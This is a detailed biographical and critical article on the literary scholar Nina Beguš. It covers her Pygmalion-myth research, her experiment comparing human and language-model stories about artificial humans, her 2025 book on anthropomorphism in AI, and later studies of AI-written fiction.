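# Nina Beguš: from comparative literature to research on AI

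## Harvard and the Pygmalion myth, to 2020

Nina Beguš is a Slovenian-born scholar of comparative literature who studies how fiction has shaped artificial intelligence (AI) and what the humanities can contribute to building it. She teaches and does research at the University of California, Berkeley, in its Center for Science, Technology, Medicine & Society, according to the University of Michigan Press page for her first book, *Artificial Humanities* (2025). *Nina Beguš* (2026), by the Ljubljana arts organisation Bunker, adds that she heads the centre's Artificial Humanities group. *What Finnegans Wake Teaches Us about AI*, an interview on the website of her old graduate school, Harvard Griffin GSAS, calls her a postdoctoral researcher, which is probably an earlier title.

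Comparative literature is the study of literature across languages, cultures and media. Harvard's Department of Comparative Literature, where Beguš trained, began as a graduate programme in 1904 and now also covers multilingualism and media history. Scholars in the field often follow a story through its versions and ask what each writer changed. Beguš has done this with the Pygmalion myth, and most of her later work on AI starts from it.

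### From Ovid's statue to ELIZA

In the myth, a sculptor falls in love with his own statue of a woman. Philostephanus, a Greek writer of the third century BCE, recorded it as a Cypriot legend in a now-lost history. Later writers and artists followed Ovid's version in the *Metamorphoses* (8 CE). Ovid's Pygmalion dislikes the real women around him and carves a perfect one in ivory. He prays to Venus, who brings the statue to life, and he marries the woman it becomes.

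Ovid's statue has no name and does not speak. In *Artificial Humanities*, Beguš (2025) describes how the statue acquired both a name and a voice in the eighteenth century. In 1741 the French writer André-François Boureau-Deslandes gave his statue senses, thought and speech in stages. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's play *Pygmalion*, written in 1762 and first staged in 1770, then popularized the name Galatea. Rousseau's Galatea points to herself and says "me", then points to the marble and says that it is no longer her. Beguš connects these lines with John Locke's account of the self as a consciousness that perceives its own thoughts. In her reading, the statue needed a name only once writers thought of her as having a mind of her own. Beguš uses "Galatea" for any artificial woman who fits this pattern, including robots and chatbots.

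In *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) describes how Pygmalion also changed around 1900, from an artist to an educator and finally a scientist. The first wholly technological Galatea, the android Hadaly, appeared a little earlier, in Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *The Future Eve* (1886). A fictional Thomas Edison builds her to replace a friend's fiancée. Villiers began the novel within about a year of the real Edison's invention of the phonograph in 1877.

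In his 1912 play *Pygmalion*, George Bernard Shaw replaced the myth's sculpture with phonetics, the study of speech sounds. Henry Higgins, a phonetician, bets that he can train Eliza Doolittle, a London flower seller with a Cockney accent, to pass for a duchess. He drills her with recordings and imitation exercises, but she also has to learn how to stand and what she may say in company. Shaw resisted later attempts to marry the two and left Eliza independent. Beguš emphasizes the writers Shaw read. He credited the phonetician Alexander Melville Bell, who had devised an alphabet called Visible Speech to teach deaf people to articulate sounds. Bell had also urged his sons to build a talking machine, and one of them, Alexander Graham Bell, later invented the telephone. Inventors were therefore already trying to make machines speak when Shaw wrote the play.

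In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a chatbot called ELIZA. It searched each typed sentence for key words and used stored patterns to turn the sentence into a reply, without understanding it. Weizenbaum named the program after Shaw's heroine because a teacher could gradually improve its speech, like hers. Beguš concludes from ELIZA that people treat machines as human and will continue to do so.

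Weizenbaum clearly took his program's name from Shaw, but the link Beguš draws between Eliza Doolittle and the Turing test is less certain. She calls Eliza an inspiration for the test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a person questioning it in writing can tell it from a human. The case rests mainly on a likeness, since Higgins and Turing both have an examiner judge a performance in language. In a 2026 podcast interview with Ross Dawson, *Nina Begus on artificial humanities, AI archetypes, limiting and productive metaphors*, Beguš said that she had found the same motif in folk tales from the Silk Road, North Africa and Native American peoples. If storytellers who never read Ovid could arrive at the plot, engineers could too, so a machine's resemblance to Galatea is weak evidence that its maker took the idea from fiction.

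### Graduate work at Harvard

When Beguš enrolled at Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences in 2014, she planned to study a version of the Pygmalion myth from the Silk Road, according to *Humanities 2.0* (2025), an issue of the school's alumni magazine, Colloquy. Two recent films led her to a different topic. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, and in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer is drawn to a robot in the form of a woman. Meanwhile, Apple and Amazon were bringing out voice assistants, Siri and Alexa, with women's voices. Beguš noticed that people tried to relate to Siri because it talked, rather than treating it as a mere search engine. She began to ask why the products and the films had appeared at the same time, and why technologists seemed to be following fictional scripts.

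Her own dates for this do not quite agree. She told Dawson in April 2026 that she had started on AI and fiction about fifteen years before, or about 2011, well before Harvard. The interest may be older than the research project, or she may have been rounding.

About 2015 she began talking to engineers at MIT who worked in affective computing, the design of machines that recognise or imitate emotion. Some ten years later she recalled that they had told her they needed her help, and that she had realised they were asking the same questions while building robots that she was asking of literature. She gives this as her reason for thinking that humanistic knowledge belongs in the building of such machines. Colloquy neither names nor quotes any of the engineers, so the story is much better evidence of how she understands her turn towards technology than of what they wanted from a student of literature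 or whether they used anything she told them.

She received her doctorate in 2020. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank she later worked for, lists two awards from her graduate years in its profile, *Nina Begus*: a Mind Brain Behavior Graduate Student Award and Harvard's Merit/Term-Time Research Award. With these awards, she became a visiting student at the University of Washington School of Medicine, where she used fictional prompts to explore how people respond to nonhuman entities, a method she later used again. Four of the six chapters in her dissertation deal with medicine or reproduction.

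### The essay on prenatal testing

Beguš also won a contest in reproductive ethics run by the journal *Voices in Bioethics*. The winning essay, *“The Identity Problem” in Prenatal Testing* (Beguš, 2020), starts from a scene in Andrew Niccol's film *Gattaca* (1997). Maria and Antonio conceived their first child naturally, and he was born with a heart defect. For their second, they choose in vitro fertilisation with preimplantation genetic testing, in which a laboratory tests embryos before a doctor transfers one to the womb. The geneticist tells them that he has removed baldness, short sight and a tendency to obesity along with the diseases, but they had wanted to leave some things to chance. Beguš calls their discomfort, and the gap between them and the geneticist, "the identity problem".

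The phrase plays on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which asks whether parents can wrong a child by making a choice without which the child would not exist. If Maria and Antonio had tested their embryos the first time, they would probably have rejected the one that became their son, so it is hard to say that conceiving him naturally harmed him. One can still say they did harm if harm includes having one child when another with better prospects could have been born instead. Beguš presents both answers without choosing between them.

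Beguš argues that people relate to an embryo in a profoundly different way once they have test results showing its sex and likely illnesses. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a factory labels every embryo with its heredity and caste, and the narrator remarks that it is now "named, identified". She counts at least five sets of values in the discussion of each test result: those of the patient, the partner, the clinician, the institution and the wider society.

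The essay's most practical argument compares embryo testing with chromosome blood tests during pregnancy. The blood tests often reveal the same things but attract much less controversy, and Beguš points out that their consequences are often more serious. The blood test comes at the end of the first trimester, so a woman who acts on the result may have to end a pregnancy she wanted, whereas embryo testing happens before she is pregnant. This is a good argument, and it relies only on the timing of the two procedures, not on fiction.

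She concludes that people should read fiction and memoirs before they make decisions on behalf of others, born or unborn. That advice has more force for conditions such as deafness or Down's syndrome, where a laboratory can identify the condition but cannot tell prospective parents what life with it is like. A memoir by someone with the condition can help them understand that. A dystopian novel helps by showing a whole society built on such choices, though its author decides the outcome.

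### The dissertation of 2020

Harvard's record dates Beguš's dissertation, *Artificial Humanities: A Literary Perspective on Creating and Enhancing Humans from Pygmalion to Cyborgs*, to 11 September 2020. Beguš (2020) explores the question "What is human?" through fiction from the twentieth century onward. She considers the fiction alongside developments, some still speculative, in AI, social robotics, neurotechnology and assisted reproduction.

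The six chapters fall into pairs. Chapters 1 and 2 deal with "posthuman language", the language of humans, AI systems and nonhuman animals. Chapters 3 and 4 examine paralysis and pygmalionism, the desire for a statue, doll or other artificial person, from medical and social perspectives. The two topics are related because Galatea begins as a body that can neither move nor speak. Chapters 5 and 6 cover assisted reproduction, including gene editing.

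Most of the fiction is American, British or Irish. Beguš adds Czech, Slovenian and Serbian works, while noting that Eastern European writers treat these subjects less extensively. The addition matters for her method because a pattern that appears only in English-language fiction might reflect one book market and one film industry. Some of the Slovenian and Serbian texts she later used in the 2025 book have never appeared in English.

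Beguš mainly argues that scientists and engineers now frame the definition of the human without being aware of it, and that literature suggests answers to the philosophical questions their technologies raise. She also makes a more theoretical argument about posthumanism, which no longer treats humans as the centre or measure of everything. Some posthumanists hold that this change has already happened, but Beguš replies that science still puts humans at the centre.

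She first used the term "artificial humanities" in the dissertation, and in *Experimental Narratives* she traces the framework to her writing of that year. She proposed investigating philosophical questions about humans, nature and technology alongside current science and engineering, rather than afterward. In the better-known "digital humanities", by contrast, scholars mostly use computers to study texts and other cultural material. In the book that grew out of the dissertation, she kept the term and narrowed the subject to language in AI.

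The abstract's boldest claim is that literature offers a level of insight "inaccessible to quantitative science". It is unclear what would count as evidence for this. On a mild reading the claim is true, since no measurement can settle whether an android is a person, but that is as good a reason to read philosophy or law as to read novels.

Better evidence would be a dated case in which a novel, or a critic's reading of it, gave engineers or doctors a distinction they lacked, and that distinction later proved right or changed what they built. Beguš opens the essay on prenatal testing by remarking that film and literature had imagined nearly all inventions beforehand. A list of those inventions would not be enough, because writers have also imagined many things that nobody has built, and the list is hard to interpret without a count of those. A controlled comparison would be stronger still.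 Several ethics committees could receive the same case, some with literary texts and some with an ordinary briefing of equal length, and judges who did not know which material each committee had received could rate the problems it found.

Even a clear success in such a trial would show only that literature had reached an insight first. "Inaccessible" means that quantitative methods could not reach it at all, and Beguš's own work is evidence against that. Her point about embryos is a claim about attitudes, so a researcher could take the hypothesis from Huxley and test it by surveying prospective parents before and after they learned a test result and counting the changes. By June 2019, more than a year before the date on the dissertation, she had run a survey with fictional prompts and a questionnaire designed mainly for quantitative analysis.

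The claim is more convincing when applied to knowledge of what an experience is like. A memoir of paralysis can convey that over two hundred pages, while a questionnaire score loses most of it. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than the one in the abstract.

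## Research posts, consulting and the storytelling experiment, 2020 to 2024

### From a laboratory to the university

Beguš had proposed in her dissertation that scholars study a technology while scientists are still developing it, and her first post after Harvard gave her the chance to do so. She joined the Berggruen Institute's 2020–2021 class of fellows and researchers, in a programme called Transformations of the Human (ToftH), which placed researchers in commercial and academic laboratories to study how AI and biotechnology challenge ideas of what it means to be human.

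Beguš joined Eoin Brodie's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to study the philosophical and human implications of research on the microbiome, the community of microbes living in a body or an environment. The topic suited her because she had written her dissertation on the question "What is human?", and people depend on bacteria that are not themselves human. Her day-to-day work in the group is hard to establish. The Berggruen Institute's profile describes the project as a continuation of her dissertation research but mentions no publication, talk or experiment that came of it. Nils Gilman, the Institute's vice president, acknowledged that the pandemic had made collaboration harder. There is no sign that the group changed its research because of her.

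The evidence for her consulting work with technology companies is even weaker, because it comes only from biographical notes, which people usually supply themselves. New Books Network's *AI and the Humanities*, an undated podcast page, describes her as the founder of InterpretAI. The page mentions an advance contract for her 2025 book, so the interview took place before the book came out. According to *Gasper Begus*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, the linguist Gašper Beguš offers consulting and product development through InterpretAI. Neither page names a client or gives a founding date.

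In October 2024, Jason Pohl, writing for Berkeley's news service, described Beguš as a researcher and lecturer in the School of Information and the Department of History, but her publisher's page for the 2025 book places her at the Center for Science, Technology, Medicine & Society. She may have moved between the two dates or held several appointments at once.

### The storytelling experiment

Pohl was reporting on *Experimental Narratives*, a study that Beguš had begun as a graduate student and that first brought her wide press attention. On 11 June 2019 Beguš recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, and asked each to continue a story. On 17 March 2023 she gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of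 text to predict, and so produce, language.

The experiment used two prompts, each two sentences long. In Prompt 1, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In Prompt 2, a human other than the creator falls in love with it. Beguš took these two types from her survey of literary versions of the Pygmalion myth. She gave the characters no names or genders so that writers would have to supply them.

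Beguš gave each prompt to half of the 250 human participants and asked for stories of 150 to 500 words. She then gave them a questionnaire of about 30 questions on their characters, their influences and themselves. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Their median age was 33, and nearly three-quarters had a college degree or higher. Each GPT version produced 20 stories per prompt on its default settings, for a total of 80. Beguš did not give the models the questionnaire. In May 2024 she added 50 stories from Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model that anyone could download.

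The human writers recorded their characters' gender and race in the questionnaire, but for the machine stories Beguš had to identify them from the text. She then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome, to find what predicted the artificial human's gender. She studied plot, narration and style through close reading, broadly following an existing rubric for creative writing.

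### Two answers to Prompt 1

A 41-year-old man with the film *Ex Machina* in mind answered Prompt 1 with a story about David, who lost Amy in a fire years ago and now lives with a copy of her. He buys her the jeans and sweaters Amy used to wear. When she struggles to answer abstract questions over a bottle of wine, he tells himself the wine is making him woozy. She tolerates the clothes and even the old videos of the real Amy, but cannot bear his constant reminders that she is less real than other people. At the end she wishes to be her own person, but the reader never learns whether she manages it.

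GPT-4's seventeenth answer to the same prompt begins "Once upon a time" and is set in a city between the mountains and the sea. Dr Elara Morgan, a brilliant inventor, builds an assistant called Aria and falls in love with her. Mr Grayson, who represents a powerful organisation, tries to acquire the technology and threatens to expose the relationship when Morgan refuses. The couple discover that the organisation wants an army of obedient humanoids. They defeat the organisation and become a symbol of hope, and the story ends with the statement that love "knows no boundaries".

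Beguš counted the blackmail among the three most inventive motifs in all 80 GPT stories, but the story still follows a scheme she found in every GPT-4 answer: setting, relationship, ethical worries, twist, resolution and moral. The reader has to work out David's self-deception, whereas GPT-4 states each motive as it comes up.

Many of the human stories lacked structure, and Beguš judged the weaker ones comparable in quality to GPT's. Eight were not fiction, and eleven contained material copied from websites. As a group, though, the human stories had a much wider range of themes. Twenty-five dealt with loneliness and eleven with grief, and some included online dating or virtual reality. Beguš reports loneliness as a theme of the human stories only, although one GPT story she quotes has a creator who is "a loner". Most GPT stories were set in invented future cities, and almost all presented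 love between humans and machines favorably.

### Gender in the stories

The clearest numerical differences concern gender. The table gives Beguš's counts as percentages and omits ten Llama stories that she generated with altered settings.

| | Human writers, 2019 | GPT-3.5, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | Llama 3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stories | 250 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Female creator | 10.8% | 5% | 52.5% | 65% |
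| Male artificial human | 26.8% | 7.5% | 45% | 0% |
| Same-sex relationship | 7.3% | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |

Beguš concludes that GPT-3.5, and particularly GPT-4, were more progressive than the human writers on gender and sexuality. Her figures support this for GPT-4 but hardly for GPT-3.5. In 24 of its 40 stories, GPT-3.5 kept the prompt's neutral wording and gave no character a gender. Two of the other 16 had a female creator, which is close to the human rate. Llama's results are also mixed, since most of its creators were women but none of the artificial humans they built was male.

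Some of GPT-4's departures from tradition also depended on the prompt. Two of its 20 answers to Prompt 1 contained a same-sex relationship, compared with eight of 20 for Prompt 2. The GPT stories still followed tradition in associating beauty mainly with female characters. Beguš counted 19 references to beauty for female artificial humans and three for male ones, but 21 references to intelligence for each.

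The prompt also affected the human writers, whose odds of making the artificial human female were about half as high under Prompt 2 as under Prompt 1. The writer's gender, age and education had no detectable effect. A likely explanation for the difference between prompts is that Prompt 2 adds a separate lover. Human writers made that lover a woman in 38% of stories, and many of them probably paired her with a male artificial human.

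A few of the counts do not add up. Beguš reports 42 artificial humans, 24 female and 18 male, in GPT-4's 40 stories, perhaps because some stories had more than one. Her combined figure of 25% for female creators in the two GPT versions is also slightly lower than the separate counts give. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the result for GPT-4.

### How far the comparison holds

Beguš says that the stories confirm how deeply the Pygmalion myth is rooted in the collective imagination. The experiment cannot show this, because both prompts already contain the plot. Anyone who follows the instructions will write about a person who makes an artificial human and someone who falls in love with it, even if they have never heard of the myth. The words "artificial human" also suggest technology, so it is not surprising that all 330 human and GPT stories involved science or engineering. A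 better test would be to tell writers only that someone had made a lifelike figure, then count how many introduced a love story. The stories are more informative about what the prompts leave open, such as the characters' genders, why the creator wants a companion and how the story ends.

The questionnaire makes some of the comparisons uneven. Human writers were asked about their characters' gender and race, and usually answered even when they had left these vague in the story. The models were not asked these questions as part of the experiment. Beguš recognises the problem for race and attributes the greater racial diversity of the human-written characters to the questionnaire. The problem also affects gender, and may explain much of why only 2% of human-written characters had no gender, compared with many in GPT-3.5's stories.

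The findings on quality rest on Beguš's own reading. She describes no second reader and no scores, and she knew which stories came from machines. Her examples are persuasive, but they do not show how often an independent reader would agree. She suggests that creative-writing professionals or crowdworkers could rate the stories later.

Forty stories per model is a small sample. GPT-4's 25% rate of same-sex relationships is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 40%, assuming the stories were independent. At least two were not, since one GPT-4 story reused the characters from the story before it. Forty stories from one model are also more like forty drafts by one author than stories by forty people, so some similarity was to be expected. The comparison still matters to readers because millions of people use the same few models.

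The human stories were written nearly four years before the GPT ones, which had the great advantage that participants could not have used ChatGPT. Beguš cites an estimate that by 2023 between a third and a half of Mechanical Turk workers were using language models for their tasks. But public attitudes to AI and to sexuality may have shifted between 2019 and 2023, which could account for part of the difference between people and GPT-4. New human stories, written under supervision without internet access, would separate the effect of time from the difference between people and the model.

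Beguš chose online workers deliberately. "I was interested in that averageness," she told Pohl, adding that most people are not professional writers. These workers are a reasonable sample for a study of common clichés but less suitable for general claims about human creativity, because they were Americans writing short pieces for pay, some in a hurry.

Pohl also quotes Beguš saying the paper shows that technologists' choices can override the values in a model's training data. In the paper, however, she only assumes that additional training made GPT-4 more egalitarian. To demonstrate this, she would have needed stories from the same model before and after that training.

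### AI-written stories since GPT-4

The study appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* on 28 October 2024, after Beguš's posts about it on X had attracted attention the year before. Harvard's Department of Comparative Literature lists coverage in the *Financial Times*, *Haaretz*, CNN Brasil and other outlets. The headline of Julia Musto's (2024) article in *The Independent*, *Humans are more creative writers than AI models*, was much broader than the study, which tested three models on two prompts. By publication, the GPT stories were 19 months old. When Beguš tried GPT-4 again in May 2024, she found more dialogue, some less formulaic openings and occasional real settings such as San Francisco. Her results therefore describe how models of 2023 and early 2024 wrote with little guidance.

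Later research has largely confirmed Beguš's observation that language models write similar stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with amateur stories from Reddit. They took one story as a reference and asked which of two others, written to the same prompt, had the more similar narrative. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was chosen in 80 to 90% of the comparisons that included it. When the reference was human, a second human story was chosen only 31% of the time. Telling the models what to avoid did little to reduce the similarity, as did raising their temperature, which makes word choice more random. Beguš had also raised GPT-4's temperature slightly and found the same formula in more ornate language. She did report that Christoph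 Heilig, who customised GPT-4 and prompted it skilfully, got better results.

"Elara", the name of the heroine in Beguš's example, has remained common in AI-generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Elara" appeared in 13.1% of the stories, and "Elias", the name GPT-4 gave an artificial human in Beguš's 2024 test, appeared in 26.5%. Over half the stories had a lighthouse.

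These names are also a problem for Beguš's method, which treats fiction as evidence of the culture that a model has absorbed. She suggested, for example, that the many inventors called Amelia in GPT-4's stories might come from the aviator Amelia Earhart. But "Elara" hardly occurs in the 2,700 contemporary novels that Hamilton and Mimno checked. For one model with public training data, they found the 11 words in fewer than 4% of the stories used in post-training, the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour. A small set of examples can therefore have a disproportionate influence on a model's stories, and a motif that recurs in them may be poor evidence of how common it is in human culture.

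Post-training also affects how stories develop. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of one model continue the same human stories. As post-training progressed, changes of theme became more even and neutral emotions replaced strong ones. Beguš needed this kind of before-and-after comparison to support her claim about gender, but Li and colleagues did not study gender. They also found that the gap between the model's stories and human ones was largest for stories from *The New Yorker* and smaller for amateur fiction. Beguš compared the machines with online workers, which probably made them look better than a comparison with professional writers would have.

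Later research also supports her complaint about moralising. *StoryScope* (2026), by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, compared 10,272 published human stories with versions by five recent models. The models explained their themes too much and favoured tidy plots with a single thread, while the human stories had more flashbacks and more moral ambiguity. A classifier that used only narrative features like these, and no stylistic ones, scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy when separating human from machine stories.

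Beguš also found that the GPT stories lacked any particular culture. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026), which cites her study, examined children's stories that five older or smaller models wrote for 193 nationalities. Between 9 and 17% of the vocabulary accounted for the differences between countries, and much of the rest was shared wording, so naming a country changed the names and food more than the plot. In contrast, *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) found that AI-generated fiction was more varied than the prestigious novels it was compared with. Wilkens used invented author biographies, which may have added variety that a two-sentence prompt does not.

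Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers like AI stories. For *I, ChatGPT*, they had 100 students write stories in a supervised laboratory and gave GPT-3.5 the same tasks. Each of 380 readers then read one story. The readers found the machine stories as novel and entertaining as the students' but felt less absorbed in them. This does not contradict Beguš, because someone who reads a single AI story cannot notice that others are nearly the same.

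Expertise also makes a large difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to those from models given only a prompt. College-educated general readers preferred the AI's writing quality, although they hardly agreed with one another. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) then tested models further trained on the complete works of the authors they were imitating. Expert judges had chosen the human writers in 82.7% of comparisons with the prompted models, but they chose the AI in 62% after the extra training. Beguš had tested GPT-4 only as released or with small changes to its settings, and she wrote in 2024 that high-quality stories could come only from people and machines working together.

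## The book "Artificial Humanities", 2025

The University of Michigan Press published *Artificial Humanities: A Fictional Perspective on Language in AI* in November 2025, in print and as a free online edition. Beguš kept the main title and the Pygmalion myth from her dissertation but changed much of the rest. She dropped the two chapters on assisted reproduction and gene editing, and combined the material on paralysis and pygmalionism from two chapters into one. The other four chapters cover chatbots and virtual assistants, social robots, the history of the concept of language, and machine writing.

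The chapter on machine writing reflects how much happened between the dissertation and the book. Beguš finished the dissertation in 2020, the year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, and the book came out in 2025, three years after ChatGPT.

### The argument

Beguš starts from the observation that fiction has given engineers and the public a picture of AI as an artificial person. Most people who try to imagine AI think of killer robots, although few real systems resemble them. She describes fiction as a store of scenarios that people draw on when they design a technology or decide how to use it.

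She argues that this picture then helped steer language technology towards imitating people. In one passage she writes that AI took a humanlike direction "partly because of our cultural conceptualizations of AI", but in another she calls the Pygmalion myth "the ultimate goal" of language-based AI in the twentieth century. The first claim, which treats fiction as one cause among several, is much easier to defend.

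Beguš believes that making AI imitate humans holds the technology back. The illusion of a person eventually breaks, and designers who try to copy humans neglect what only a machine can do. Unlike industrial machines, which did what their operators ordered, machines that learn can surprise the people who built them. She therefore wants people to "conceptualize, build, and use AI as a fundamentally nonhuman agent", even if they cannot help perceiving it as humanlike.

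Finally, Beguš wants scholars of literature, film and philosophy to work with engineers during design, because these scholars have long studied what people mean by "human". She thinks criticism of a finished product comes too late, and she writes that the time for critique of conversational AI has run out.

### From Eliza Doolittle to Siri

Beguš develops the argument most fully in her first chapter, which runs from Shaw's Eliza to today's virtual assistants. She reads two scenes in the play, in which Higgins tests his pupil, as early Turing tests. In the first, he takes Eliza to his mother's house with orders to talk only about the weather and everybody's health. When his mother asks whether it will rain, Eliza recites a forecast about a shallow depression moving east, and the guests take her odd manner for a new fashion. In the second, after months of further training, she passes at a grand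 social event. Her only flaw is that an interpreter finds her English too perfect for an Englishwoman and decides she must be a Hungarian princess.

Weizenbaum's ELIZA also relied on a narrow script. In its best-known version, DOCTOR, the program parodied a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum wanted to show how shallow the program was, and he was surprised that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Computer scientists now call this tendency to treat a program as a person the Eliza effect. It occurs even when users know they are typing to a machine.

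Higgins treats Eliza much as people now treat a virtual assistant. Near the end of the play he tells her to order a ham and a Stilton cheese and to buy him gloves and a tie, and he complains that he does not know his appointments without her. In Shaw's ending she leaves him, but in the 1938 film and the later musical, *My Fair Lady*, she comes back and he asks for his slippers. Beguš sees these later endings as a step towards the digital assistant as a dutiful servant.

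Apple told the first users of Siri to talk to it as they would to a person. When a user asked about its favourite animal in 2023, Siri replied that software doesn't usually get to choose one, but named Yorkshire terriers anyway and asked for the user's favourite. Google went further and gave the actress who voiced its Assistant a life story for the character. The character comes from Colorado, has a physics professor and a research librarian for parents, once won $100,000 on a children's quiz show and enjoys kayaking.

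Beguš said in a 2023 interview with Napkin Poetry Review, *The ‘Art’ in ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, that she began the book because she wondered why companies made their technology in the human image. Her example was the default female voices of virtual assistants.

### Did fiction shape the design?

Some of the links in this history are well documented. Weizenbaum himself explained where ELIZA's name came from. Hanson Robotics modelled Sophia, a talking robot it built in 2015, partly on Audrey Hepburn, who played Eliza in the film of *My Fair Lady*. The makers of Pyggy, a chatbot for improvised theatre, said Shaw's play had partly inspired it. But these examples mostly concern names and faces. ELIZA would have worked the same way under another name, and Hanson may have just wanted the face of a famous beauty.

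Beguš acknowledges that there is no evidence that Turing saw or read *Pygmalion*. His letters show that he enjoyed *Back to Methuselah*, another Shaw play, in which a scientist called Pygmalion makes an artificial man and woman. Beguš also discusses a much older forerunner of the Turing test, which comes from philosophy and is closer to Turing's proposal than anything in Shaw. In 1637 René Descartes argued that an automaton might utter words but could not arrange them to reply to whatever someone said to it.

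Beguš counts Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, among the inventors who felt Galatea's charm. As a boy he was captivated by a silver dancing automaton, which he later bought and displayed at home beside his calculating machines. He is an awkward example, though, because, as she notes, he designed his engines purely for calculation, so his fascination did not lead to a humanlike machine.

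The similarities between ELIZA and Siri also have a simple practical explanation. A program that understands little can keep a conversation going by returning the question, whether or not its designer knows any fiction. People already know how to talk, so they need little instruction to use a machine that converses. Beguš cites work from 1996 by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who showed that people respond to computers and television as if they were real people. A company could take advantage of that response without drawing on a myth. She also describes how the middle classes in Britain and other rich countries moved from human servants to digital ones, which may explain the assistant's servant role better than Shaw does. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would sound human even if nobody gave them a character.

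Her best reply is that usefulness explains only part of the design. An assistant needs a clear voice and good answers, but it does not need a home state or a hobby. Beguš argues that language is so closely tied to people that engineers struggle to give it to a machine without adding other human attributes. Training data cannot be the whole explanation either, because ELIZA had a humanlike manner decades before large language models existed. Her claim is therefore plausible for the details of a persona, such as its gender and the kind of relationship it offers, but much less convincing as an explanation of why engineers wanted machines to talk at all.

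In April 2026 she told Dawson that technologists name films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* as influences in a way that affirms products they are already developing. They take the appealing companion from these stories and ignore the rest, such as the assistant in *Her* breaking up with the man who loves her. The criticism is fair, but it weakens the causal argument because it implies that the technologists had their plans before they drew on the films. Dated design documents would help settle the matter if they showed that a team discussed a story before choosing a persona.

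Fiction can also affect a model directly, as training data. In *Making AI More Human*, a 2026 interview in Nautilus, Nick Hilden asked Beguš about Hany Farid's worry that models trained on stories about the Terminator and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, have learned to behave like them. She said she shared this worry. Such an effect is easier to test than fiction's influence on engineers, since researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one without these stories, and compare their behavior.

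### What a nonhuman AI might be like

Beguš has found very few examples of the alternative she wants, even in fiction. The main exception is the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. One of his invented scientific graphs shows computers adopting human languages and then developing their own, that people cannot understand. In *Her*, the assistant Samantha can describe her changed world only by comparing it to a book whose words are drifting apart. Alex Garland wrote a scene for *Ex Machina* that showed the world as the robot sees it, but he left it out because he could not make it work on screen.

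Beguš takes these failures to show how strong the humanlike picture is. They may also show that people need some human comparison to make sense of a machine. If so, an assistant designed without one could be harder to use, and its mistakes harder to notice.

"We cannot inhibit anthropomorphism," Beguš told Nautilus. People anthropomorphized ELIZA, which used only text, so plainer design would not end the habit, though it could still make a difference. She cites two studies by Pataranutaporn and colleagues which found that how an AI agent is introduced to users affects how they interact with it. She also told Dawson that people will use AI differently depending on whether they think of it as a mirror, a teacher or an assistant, and that even an inaccurate metaphor can be productive. Her position therefore allows for a machine that talks, as long as its makers do not present it as a person.

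The claim that imitation limits the technology needs more evidence. Beguš's examples of what machines can do in their own way include protein folding and an unprecedented move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Both came in the same decade as Siri and Alexa, so humanlike products did not prevent them. Such products may have drawn money and talented people away from other work, but showing that would require figures on spending and hiring.

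### Machine writing

In her fifth chapter, Beguš asks what kind of writing a language model produces. The model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning. It uses the relations among these numbers to predict what comes next. Beguš calls this "hyper-structuralism". Structuralists, following the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, treated language as a system of related signs, but in her account they still assumed a speaker and a world to speak about. A language model has only the relations, so one can argue that its words have no meaning. She was surprised that the relations among words in text contain enough information about language for a machine to write fluently.

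She concludes that AI writing can have artistic quality without experience or consciousness behind it. For example, she could describe the sound of an iceberg without ever having heard one. She says a model's description would probably be more accurate than hers because it draws on the reports of many people who have heard one. Her example is a good answer to the view that authors can write only about what they have lived through, but the model's description still depends on the experience of the people who heard the iceberg.

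Beguš also thinks critics should not judge AI texts as if people had written them. "I'm not that interested if AI is writing well by human standards," she told Napkin Poetry Review. She compared AI writing with the work of Oulipo, a French group of writers and mathematicians who wrote under strict formal rules. One of them, Georges Perec, wrote a novel without the letter "e". She also pointed to AlphaGo's unexpected move as evidence that a machine can do something original in a game people have explored for thousands of years.

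The comparison with Go has an important weakness. Go has a winner, so players could tell that the strange move was good, but nothing comparable settles whether a strange poem is good. In the interview, Beguš calls for new criteria but doesn't propose any. Until someone does, it will be hard to distinguish a new kind of art from a failed attempt at the old kind. Human standards have also been useful to Beguš, who relied on a creative-writing rubric in her storytelling experiment.

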